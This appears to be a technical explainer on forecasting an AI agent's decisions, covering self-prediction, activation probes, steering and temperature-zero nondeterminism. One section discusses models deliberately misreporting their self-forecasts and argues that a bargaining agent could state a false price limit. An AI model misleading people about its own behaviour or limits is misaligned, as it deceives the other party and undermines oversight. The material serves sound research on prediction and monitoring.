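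Karvonen and colleagues tried to keep Qwen3-8B's behaviour from shifting while they trained it to predict itself. They added a penalty for changing the probabilities it gave to tokens in ordinary conversations. Its behaviour barely changed, but its predictions were no better than those of the version trained without the penalty. The method could still be useful to a developer who wants to add self-prediction to a finished model without changing how it behaves.

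### When the model has a reason to mislead

A wrong self-report can come from ignorance or concealment. Blandfort and Pawar looked for concealment with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would show, then repeated the question without the sensitive one. The difference between the two counts shows whether the model would show the sensitive behaviour, without the model having to say so directly. The technique took about half of all their forecasting calls, and the resulting forecasts had an average correlation of zero with behaviour. Other ways of making an admission easier worked only for individual models. Ignorance therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, but the researchers could not fully rule out deliberate misreporting.

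A model that learns its forecast will be used against it has a further reason to misreport, though this is an argument from incentives rather than an experimental finding. Suppose the buying agent would pay up to $70 for the bicycle, and the seller asks for its limit before naming a price. If the agent answers truthfully, the seller can charge $70. If it claims a limit of $60 and the seller believes it, its owner saves $10. An agent told to get a good price would be following its instructions by giving the lower number.

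A seller who expects the buyer's model to protect its owner will distrust any answer that would lower the price, so the seller may learn very little by asking. The seller could instead ask a separate copy of the model without mentioning the sale. That copy has no owner to protect, but it also hasn't been given the buyer's price limit, and it may infer what the question is for.

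## Reading the decision before the model has finished

A predictor that has the target's weights doesn't need to rely on the model's own forecast. It can give the model the actual prompt, let the model process that prompt once, and read the coming decision from the activations before any reasoning appears. This is a partial run. It repeats the first part of a full run and skips the reasoning. (In the bargaining tests, the hidden states came from an outside observer model. Here they come from the target itself.)

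### Building a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3.5-9B). A probe usually reads one layer's list at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed everything before it.

To build the probe, the predictor runs the model in full on some hundreds of prompts and records both the activations and the decisions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, then take the difference of means. They average the activations for the prompts where the model ended up answering "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

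w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new prompt with activations x gets the score

cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

The score is 1 if x points in the same direction as w, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the list had only two numbers. The buying agent accepted two offers that produced (3, 1) and (5, 3), and rejected two that produced (1, 4) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so their difference, w, is (3, −1). The accepted offers score 0.80 and 0.65 and the rejected ones −0.08 and 0.14, so a cut-off of 0.4 separates them. If the $65 offer produces (2, 1), its score is 5/√50, or about 0.71, and the forecast is "accept".

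With thousands of numbers and only a few runs, some direction will separate the two groups by chance, so the probe needs testing on new prompts. Another common probe, logistic regression, learns a weight for each number and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

### Decisions readable from the prompt

Cox and colleagues tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models reasoned step by step before answering, though their developers had not trained them specifically for long reasoning. For each model and kind of question, the researchers built a probe from 500 examples and tested it on 500 others. The table shows averages over the five models.

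| Question | AUC of the probe before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Does this follow from the clues about the order of objects? | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes scored low on the logic task because the models work out those answers during the reasoning. This is plausible, but reasoning improved accuracy on the sports questions by almost as much, and the probes still did well there. Within the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and was also the easiest model for the probes to read. The gain in accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how early an answer becomes readable.

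A high AUC also doesn't prove that the model's answer is already fixed. One test sentence has a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone, and a classifier given only the text could guess that the model will call it anachronistic. A predictor that works from the text alone doesn't need the model's weights.

The method worked less well on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The AUC exceeded 0.9 for anachronisms but was considerably lower than the other models' on the remaining tasks.

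Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got better results with reasoning models by predicting a different kind of choice, whether the model would call a tool or reply in words. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request and a list of tools, such as a weather service. A logistic-regression probe applied before the first token of reasoning had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.90 in the other.

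The probe's accuracy fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 100 percent by the end. Its forecasts from the prompt matched its readings at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. In one of the two test sets, a tool call was the right response in about 57 percent of cases. If the models called tools about that often, the probe would beat always guessing a tool call by more than 20 percentage points.

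### Changing the decision by steering

A probe might detect something that correlates with the decision without causing it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activations while the model runs. If w has nothing to do with how the model decides, adding a small multiple of it should rarely change the decision.

Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed the models towards or away from tool calls, using 100 cases for each combination of model, test set and direction. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, this changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent. Pushing along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

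In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play the song. When steered, it set the volume to 100 after reasoning as if the volume control could play music.

Cox and colleagues found that steering along w changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. The random pushes also changed answers, at a rate that approached 50 percent at high strengths, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. On GPT-OSS 20B, steering along w had almost no more effect than the random pushes, even on anachronisms, where the probe worked well.

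In both studies, steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so, as Cox and colleagues point out, it may have acted directly on the final answer. The experiments therefore show that w can influence a decision, but not that the activations at the end of the prompt have already fixed it. A predictor can use a reliable sign of the decision even if that sign doesn't cause it, although one that does is probably more likely to remain reliable on new kinds of prompt.

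### Forecasting the activations of the answer

An ordinary probe needs new training examples for each kind of decision it predicts. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) describes a more general method, which uses the prompt's activations to forecast the average activations the model would have while writing its answer. Any probe trained on finished answers can then be applied to that forecast.

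In one study, researchers had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 prompts from real chats four times each, and trained neural networks on the results. On new chat prompts, the best-scoring type of network had an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear formula. On two other collections of prompts, its R² was 0.73 and 0.68. Some of this success may come from predicting the subject of the answer, since a recipe and a computer program would produce different activations anyway. The R² doesn't show how well the method would separate "accept" from "reject".

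In a second test, which is more informative about decisions, He and Jiralerspong trained probes on real answers to detect unwanted behaviour, such as deception, and applied them to the forecast activations. For comparison, they trained classifiers to predict the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations. The network's forecasts did better than these classifiers in all four groups of behaviour, but some of the gains were small. Someone who wants to predict just one decision might reasonably start with a direct classifier.

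The method can also predict how much a model's answers will vary. One version ranked chat prompts by the spread of Qwen3.5's answers, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the measured one. A forecast like this could help estimate a noise ceiling without repeated runs. For Gemma 4, the best correlation was only 0.37.

The forecast can use activations from a model other than the target. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5-7B predicted the average answer activations of Qwen3.5 with an R² of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3.5's own. For Gemma 4's answer activations, the R² was 0.82 using Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 using Gemma 4 itself. Collecting the target's answer activations for training still required its weights.

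### Decisions that form during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a decision that a partial run would not have revealed. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to stay silent or step in, for example to correct a factual error. Mendi and Bent trained probes at several points in the model's reasoning and compared them with a classifier that was given only the text of the conversation.

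| What the predictor reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text of the conversation only | 0.63 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.66 |
| Activations 25 to 75 percent of the way through the reasoning | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.98 |

The probe on the prompt was barely better than the text classifier, and including three-quarters of the reasoning added almost nothing. These figures come from short, reconstructed conversations, and the test along the reasoning chain used 196 cases. On complete conversations, the activations at the end of the prompt contained a modest signal beyond the text, but much less than the activations at the end of the reasoning.

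Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to give its decision immediately. A probe on the prompt's activations then had an AUC of 0.997. But in this version the decision is the next token, so those activations must already contain the information used to produce it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether a probe could identify Qwen3.5-4B's answer to a puzzle before the model finished reasoning. Each puzzle had several candidate answers, and the model solved 99 percent of them with reasoning. At the end of the prompt, the probe identified the eventual answer only 18 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and it did no better halfway through the reasoning. Its accuracy was still 18 percent sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, then rose to 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before.

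Han and colleagues then looked at the token just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the name about to appear in 97 percent of cases, while another, trained on the final answer, identified that answer in only 22 percent. A predictor who stops a run partway could therefore mistake the next word for the decision. This confusion doesn't always arise. In a second experiment, which used a different model, multiple-choice knowledge questions and a more flexible probe, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be mentioned.

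Models also seem to need most of their reasoning for arithmetic. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in problems with several digits, the model's preferred answer usually settled on the correct value only near the end of the reasoning.

### Habit and calculation

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of easy and hard questions. It tests DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, probes predicted the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy began near chance and improved gradually.

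Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. When Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained from it on the same questions, the probes could generally read the larger models' answers earlier. A stronger model can probably recall or work out more while it processes the prompt.

A predictor can look for early decisions without a probe. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced six model set-ups to answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of reasoning. The table shows how often a set-up gave the same answer every time.

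| What the model had to produce | Cases in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| A choice of tool | 87–99% |
| A search query | 54–88% |
| A multiple-choice answer | 50–68% |
| A number, usually from a mathematics problem | 8–31% |

These shares slightly understate how well the first forced answer predicts the last, because an answer can change and then change back. The order suggests a distinction between habit and calculation. A request for the weather matches a weather tool almost directly, and training probably included many similar pairs, but the answer to a new mathematics problem depends on intermediate results that the model has not yet produced.

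Deciding whether to speak is a yes-or-no choice, like deciding whether to call a tool, but in Mendi and Bent's task the model made it late. When Qwen3-8B had to decide without reasoning, it spoke at 99 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. It could not tell the cases apart in a single pass and needed the reasoning to do so. The number of options therefore seems to matter less than whether the model can already make the distinction while reading the prompt.

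Before building a probe, the predictor can make the model answer a sample of cases without reasoning and compare the answers with those from full runs. If they usually agree, a partial run should work. If they don't, a probe might still detect information that the forced answers don't reflect, but a full run may be the only reliable option.

An answer that forms early can still change. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a flawed version that pointed to the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probes had been almost perfect, this changed 52 to 78 percent of correct answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 14 percent of them. New information during the reasoning, such as a search result, could similarly overturn an agent's early choice. Random draws can also overturn it, and a probe on the prompt cannot predict them, so the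 noise ceiling still applies.

In the bicycle deal, checking $65 against a $100 budget is easy enough that the result might be readable from the prompt. Deciding whether to hold out for $60 is harder. In the simulated stock market described earlier, most of the uncertainty about a trade lay in the analysis the target wrote first. None of the probing experiments involved bargaining, so it is unclear which of these cases an ordinary negotiation resembles.

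### What a partial run saves

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reasoning has 5,000. A full run processes the prompt, then generates the reasoning and a few more tokens for the answer. A partial run only processes the prompt, so it handles about one-sixth as many tokens.

The saving in cost is usually larger, because each generated token needs its own pass and tends to cost more. If a generated token costs r times as much as a prompt token, the full run costs

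(1,000 + 5,000r) / 1,000 = 1 + 5r

times as much as the partial run. With r = 5, the ratio in the Claude price list quoted earlier, that is 26 times. A predictor running the model on its own machines can save a little more by stopping at the layer the probe reads.

A middle course is to let the model reason until a probe predicts its decision with high confidence, then stop. Boppana and colleagues report that this cut the number of generated tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The table applies those savings to the example, without counting the probe or the final answer.

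| Method | Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Cost in prompt tokens, if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 1,000 | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| Early stop, 30 percent saved | 1,000 | 3,500 | 18,500 |
| Early stop, 80 percent saved | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Probe on the prompt | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

When a decision is easy to read early, running the model in full may also take little compute. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' steering tests, the unsteered reasoning averaged from about 160 to 1,060 tokens, depending on the group of cases. If the reasoning in the example took 500 tokens instead of 5,000, the full run would need only 3.5 times as much compute as the partial run.

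### What the method needs

A probe requires the model's weights, so the seller of the folding bike could not use one on an agent that runs on Claude. The agent's developer could use one, and so could a firm that runs an open-weight agent itself. The predictor also needs the prompt, including the owner's instructions, or a good guess at it.

The labelled examples come from full runs. Collecting 500 of them, as Cox and colleagues did for each task, would mean generating 2.5 million tokens if each chain were 5,000 tokens long. The probe would have to replace another 500 full runs before it saved any generated tokens, or more if test cases also had to be generated. A firm that has already logged its agent's prompts and decisions can avoid most of this work, because it only has to reprocess the old prompts to get the activations. Forecasting whole answers takes far more preparation, which He and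 Jiralerspong estimate at about 400 hours of GPU time for collecting activations and 500 for their main training runs and comparisons.

Each model also needs its own probe. Activations mean different things in different models and often differ in length, with 2,560 numbers per token in Qwen3.5-4B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe may not even work on another kind of prompt for the same model. When Mendi and Bent applied a probe trained on short, reconstructed conversations to complete ones, it performed near chance. A predictor should therefore collect examples from the same kind of prompt that the agent will face, and test the probe again whenever the owner changes the instructions or the developer updates the model.

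## Why the same prompt can give a different answer at temperature zero

When methods that use less compute fail, a predictor can still run the target model in full. However, two runs on the same prompt often produce different text on a shared server, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. The runs can round their arithmetic differently, and a rounding difference sometimes changes a word.

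### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps two to three decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078).

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that the order of addition can change the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the 16-bit format BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number BF16 can store, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result. FP32 makes such differences smaller and rarer but doesn't eliminate them.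 For example, the last digits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depend on the order.

To compute a logit, a language model calculates many intermediate numbers, each a sum of thousands of products, so the order of addition can affect the result at many points.

### Other people's requests change the order

A graphics processor has many cores that work in parallel. To use them fully, a server groups requests from different users into a batch. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add their partial results. This is faster but adds the numbers in a different order.

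*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) identifies changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models give different answers at temperature zero. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so if the seller sends the $65 offer once at noon and once at midnight, the server may add the same numbers in two different orders. This is called a lack of batch invariance. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), from the developers of the widely used model-serving program SGLang, gives the same explanation.

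Parallel execution alone does not normally make a language model's answers vary, although this is a more common explanation. According to that explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the processor adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper, and tests it by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor. The cores ran in parallel every time, and the results were identical to the last bit. Some programs do add results as they arrive, but a language model normally needs none of them to produce text.

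In a second test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of a matrix on its own and then together with the other rows. The values for that row differed between the two calculations, though each gives the same result every time it runs. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore return the same answers, but the variation looks random to a user who controls only one of those requests. Software can avoid it by keeping the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, and some serving programs now offer a mode that does so.

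The effect of batch size is irregular. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared texts processed alone with the same texts processed in a batch. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same pattern of errors, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. In another test, batching changed the gap between the two leading tokens at about 54 percent of positions when the texts were 256 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. Testing only the longer texts would therefore have made the model look perfectly repeatable.

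### From a rounding error to a different word

Under greedy decoding, a rounding error matters only if it changes which token leads. Suppose the error in each logit is at most ε. In the worst case the leader's logit falls by ε and the runner-up's rises by ε, so the leader can lose its place only if

logit gap ≤ 2ε

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In a run with a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.125. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can close such a gap for logits in that range.

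The leading token is much less likely to change when the gap is larger. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked 32,640 positions in ordinary text using FP16, a 16-bit format that is more precise than BF16. Moving from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the leading token at 62 positions, and the gap had been below 0.05 at all of them. Only 4.3 percent of positions had gaps that small, and even there the leading token usually stayed the same. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

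They also compared three number formats on one model and one type of processor.

| Number format | Typical change in the gap | Leading tokens changed, of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.084 | 320 |

Another of their experiments supports the idea that small gaps cause the changes. They fine-tuned a model on school mathematics problems with a penalty for small gaps. In about 30,000 steps, 128 tokens changed, compared with 197 after ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower.

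Once one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts, and later differences can be as large as those between any two answers. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the intermediate numbers that the software stores for each token. The difference between the two runs stayed small and flat until the first changed token, where it jumped to more than 40 times its previous size. This suggests that long texts diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, whereas Yuan and colleagues describe small errors as accumulating while the model writes.

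### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8 percent of the time. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

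All the answers shared their first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so the difference at that point would not have mattered to someone predicting only which city the model would say Feynman was born in.

Chu and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks. They compared runs in batches of various sizes with a reference run, and counted a flip when the two produced different tokens after identical text. They ignored everything after the first flip because the runs were then continuing different texts. Between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of steps flipped, depending on the model and the test. In four of the models, at least 94 percent of flips were between the two most likely tokens. Flips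 in the fifth, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, involved lower-ranked tokens more often.

Small rates add up over a whole answer. If each step flips with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in n tokens is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 300-token answer, this gives a 59 percent chance of a change somewhere at f = 0.003 and 98 percent at f = 0.013. Steps aren't independent, since uncertain passages contain several near-ties in a row, but the formula can work well on average. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on mathematics problems, the model with ordinary fine-tuning had a flip rate of about 0.66 percent and an average answer length of 119 tokens. The formula predicts that 54 percent of answers would change, and 53.8 percent did.

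These rates are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave very differently. In the Feynman test, none of 1,000 runs diverged in the first 102 tokens, although about one in four would be expected to at even the lowest of Chu's rates. The near-ties for a given prompt occur at particular places in the text, and repeating the request makes no difference where there are none.

Answers vary most in models that reason at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16, and zero in FP32. For a comparable model without long reasoning, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.7 points. The reasoning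 model's chains are far longer, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens in such models often have almost equal probabilities.

The 9-point figure is larger than usual because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, each worth more than three points. On a test with 500 questions, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Accuracy can also understate how many answers changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

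### How often the decision changes

When the text changes between runs, the decision often stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2024 in which final answers were often much more stable than the texts that contained them. Newer studies have measured the difference.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems under greedy decoding, with prefix caching on and off. Prefix caching lets a server reuse earlier work when prompts begin the same way. Like a change of batch size, it can alter the rounding. The figures are shares of all the problems.

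| Model | Text changed | Right answer became wrong | Wrong answer became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Between a third and a half of the texts changed, but only 2 to 5 percent of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That is about one in every 9 to 16 changed texts. The total share of answers that changed must be somewhat higher, because one wrong answer can replace another.

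A predictor who runs a private copy of a model may use different software from the model's owner. When Verma switched between two programs for computing attention, one of the main operations in a language model, 39 to 55 percent of output texts changed. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B with the same program changed fewer than 1 percent. Verma did not measure how many decisions the switch changed.

Some models choose from a fixed list in a single step, without writing any reasoning. The decision is then one token or one set of scores, so no earlier token can flip and change it. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested such models, along with ordinary language models told to reply with one letter, on thousands of questions about social stereotypes. Reshuffling the questions so that each landed in a different batch changed 0.52 percent of 1.19 million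 decisions. The least stable model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, changed up to 4.2 percent of its decisions. When asked which parents were attentive, it chose the low-income parents under one shuffle and the affluent parents under two others.

Other tests of one-step decisions give similar figures:

- In *Which Differences Matter?* (2026), reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 1.95 percent of a base model's 5,176 choices, and 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the choices of its fine-tuned versions.
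- *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) put 50 questions twice to five decision models on commercial servers. Four made the same choice every time and the fifth did so 96 percent of the time, although most of them returned slightly different probabilities.
- Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, reran a small decision model in FP32 with other batch sizes and orders, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed.

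Rounding causes much less error than not knowing the prompt, so a seller who has to guess how the buying agent's instructions are worded should worry about the prompt first. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the order of two answer options, Qwen3.5-0.8B changed its choice on 38 to 73 percent of questions, depending on the topic.

Agents are much less repeatable than one-step models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), coding agents attempted 500 software repairs ten times each. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs but did not prevent it. For Qwen3-32B, the median position of the first difference moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. One agent built on that model solved 19.8 percent of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2 percent in its best. Overall scores varied about as much at temperature zero as with sampling.

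In one case, two runs wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in Django, a web framework. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

In the same study, an agent built on Devstral 2 and run at temperature zero was 24.9 percentage points more likely to solve a task at least once in five attempts than in one attempt. If an agent solves a given task with probability p, that gap can't exceed 4p(1 − p), and two runs have opposite outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). Two runs must therefore have disagreed at least 12 percent of the time, averaged over the tasks. Rounding may not explain all of this disagreement, because the agent used a commercial server whose set-up the researchers didn't control,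 and the tools it called may have behaved differently from run to run.

### Near-ties in the decision

A token flip can change the model's decision in two ways. It can happen at the token that states the choice, but only if "accept" and "reject" have nearly equal logits there. It can also happen earlier, in the reasoning, and lead to a different line of thought, which changes the decision only if it leads to a different choice.

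A simple model shows how much the second case depends on the decision itself. Suppose a share q of the language model's plausible lines of thought end in "accept", and a flip swaps one line for another at random. The two decisions then differ with probability 2q(1 − q), as they would in two independent replays. The last column combines this with the 59 to 98 percent chance of at least one flip in 300 tokens.

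| Share of lines of thought that end in "accept" | Chance that a changed text changes the decision | Chance that a second run decides differently |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1–2% |
| 95% | 10% | 6–9% |
| 80% | 32% | 19–31% |
| 50% | 50% | 30–49% |

This probably overstates the risk, because the two texts are identical up to the flip and may already contain most of the argument. Still, in Verma's results, 6 to 11 percent of changed texts went from a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, which is close to the row for 95 percent. A rounding flip acts like an unintended random draw, and it does the most harm in the same cases where sampling would.

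Khan and Tiwari provide direct evidence that close decisions change most easily. They stored their model's weights with four bits each, which is much coarser rounding than a change of batch size causes, and checked which decisions changed. The model's original margin between the leading options predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.91.

A buying agent with a limit of $100 should accept a price of $65 for the folding bike in every run, because the price is well below its limit. If the owner's instructions make $65 barely acceptable, the model may accept in one run and refuse in the next. But a forecast would be most useful to the seller at such a price, close to the buyer's limit.

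A seller with access to the model can look for such cases by repeating the offer, or by also trying $63 and $67. Comparisons between two prices need a baseline. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) advises measuring how often identical replays disagree, and not reporting any difference smaller than that rate as a real effect.

A close decision can be fragile even when the arithmetic is repeatable. Joshi and colleagues argue that a single deterministic answer can hide how fragile a model is, and report that models that looked perfectly reliable on one wording of a task often failed on a paraphrase. An agent close to undecided about accepting $65 would give the same answer every time on batch-invariant software, but one unfamiliar sentence in its owner's instructions could still reverse that answer.

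## Setting up an exact replay and what it costs

An exact replay has to repeat every calculation that produced the target's text. The table lists what the two runs must share. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor.

| What must match | Who can know it | What goes wrong if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and version | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | The predictor runs a different model |
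| Full prompt, including hidden instructions | The agent's owner | The model responds to a different situation |
| Sampling settings and seed | Whoever sends the request, if the server accepts a seed | The random draws differ |
| Numerical precision | The server's operator | The logits round differently |
| Kernels | The server's operator | Sums add up in a different order |
| Hardware and parallel layout | The server's operator | The same software picks different kernels |
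| Batch context | The server's operator, once the run has happened | The order of addition depends on other users' requests |
| Every tool result | The agent's owner, once the tool has answered | The model continues from different facts |

An owner who runs an agent on its own machines can fix or record all eight, while the seller of the folding bike knows almost none of them. Even the owner can't know in advance which other requests will arrive or what a live web page will return, so exact replay is mainly a way to repeat a run that has already happened. A predictor can produce the target's text beforehand only if the server's output doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch and the target's tools give predictable answers.

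### Differences that are easy to miss

Two companies can serve the same open model and get different behaviour. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies hosting the model Kimi K2. Some of them reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version in how the model used tools.

The prompt can also change without anyone editing it. The template for Llama 3.2, which wraps the user's text before the model reads it, normally inserts the date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that when a test ran past midnight, the new date changed the output for up to 37.6 percent of prompts. Those outputs would otherwise have matched, and the mismatch looked like a hardware fault.

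A shared seed removes most, but not all, of the randomness in sampling. Karvonen and colleagues fed another server's finished text to their own copy of the model and, using the same seed, checked which token it would have chosen at each position. Over 98 percent of the tokens matched. Two runs that each generate their own text would diverge after the first mismatch. If each token had an independent 98 percent chance of matching, only about two in 1,000 answers of 300 tokens would match completely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports similar mismatches in a test of OpenAI's service that used thousands of requests with fixed seeds. The mismatches were rare and occurred at a small number of token positions.

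Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking a finished text this way is three to five times as fast as generating it. A predictor can't use this shortcut because the target model hasn't generated its text yet.

Changing the hardware can often change a model's output. Cooper and colleagues ran three models with greedy decoding on three types of Nvidia processor. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the text differed between at least two of the processor types on 31 to 100 percent of problems. Calculating in FP32 instead of BF16 reduced this to at most 0.51 percent.

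Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions with a logit gap below a small value x is about ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If changing the processor shifts the gap by Δ, and half of these shifts are towards a tie, the chance of a flip at each token is roughly

p = ½ρ|Δ|

In BF16, the typical shift was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, p is about 0.3 percent, so about 60 percent of 300-token answers would change somewhere. With the typical shift in FP32, fewer than one answer in 1,000 would change.

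Cooper and colleagues also built kernels that add numbers in the same order on all three processors. With these kernels, one problem still differed in one of the twelve combinations, but its final answer stayed the same. Changing the number of processors a model is split across causes similar differences, because the processors then combine their partial sums in a different order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that also keep this order fixed. But a predictor can reproduce a target this way only if the target's server uses the same kernels.

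Without such kernels, the predictor needs the same type of processor. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every logit and token matched across 10,000 runs on two separate machines with H100 processors and identical software. When an A100 replaced one of the H100s, the logits differed slightly.

### Ways to make a server repeatable

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have a mode for this. A user can turn the mode on with a single setting but may have to change others too. On Huawei's Ascend chips, according to vLLM's *batch invariance* guide, the mode doesn't work with prefix caching or with splitting long prompts into chunks, so the user has to turn these features off.

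Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the throughput of an SGLang server handling 11 requests. It generated 931 tokens per second when none of the requests required deterministic output. When one did, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for all 11, and throughput fell by 56 percent to about 415 tokens per second.

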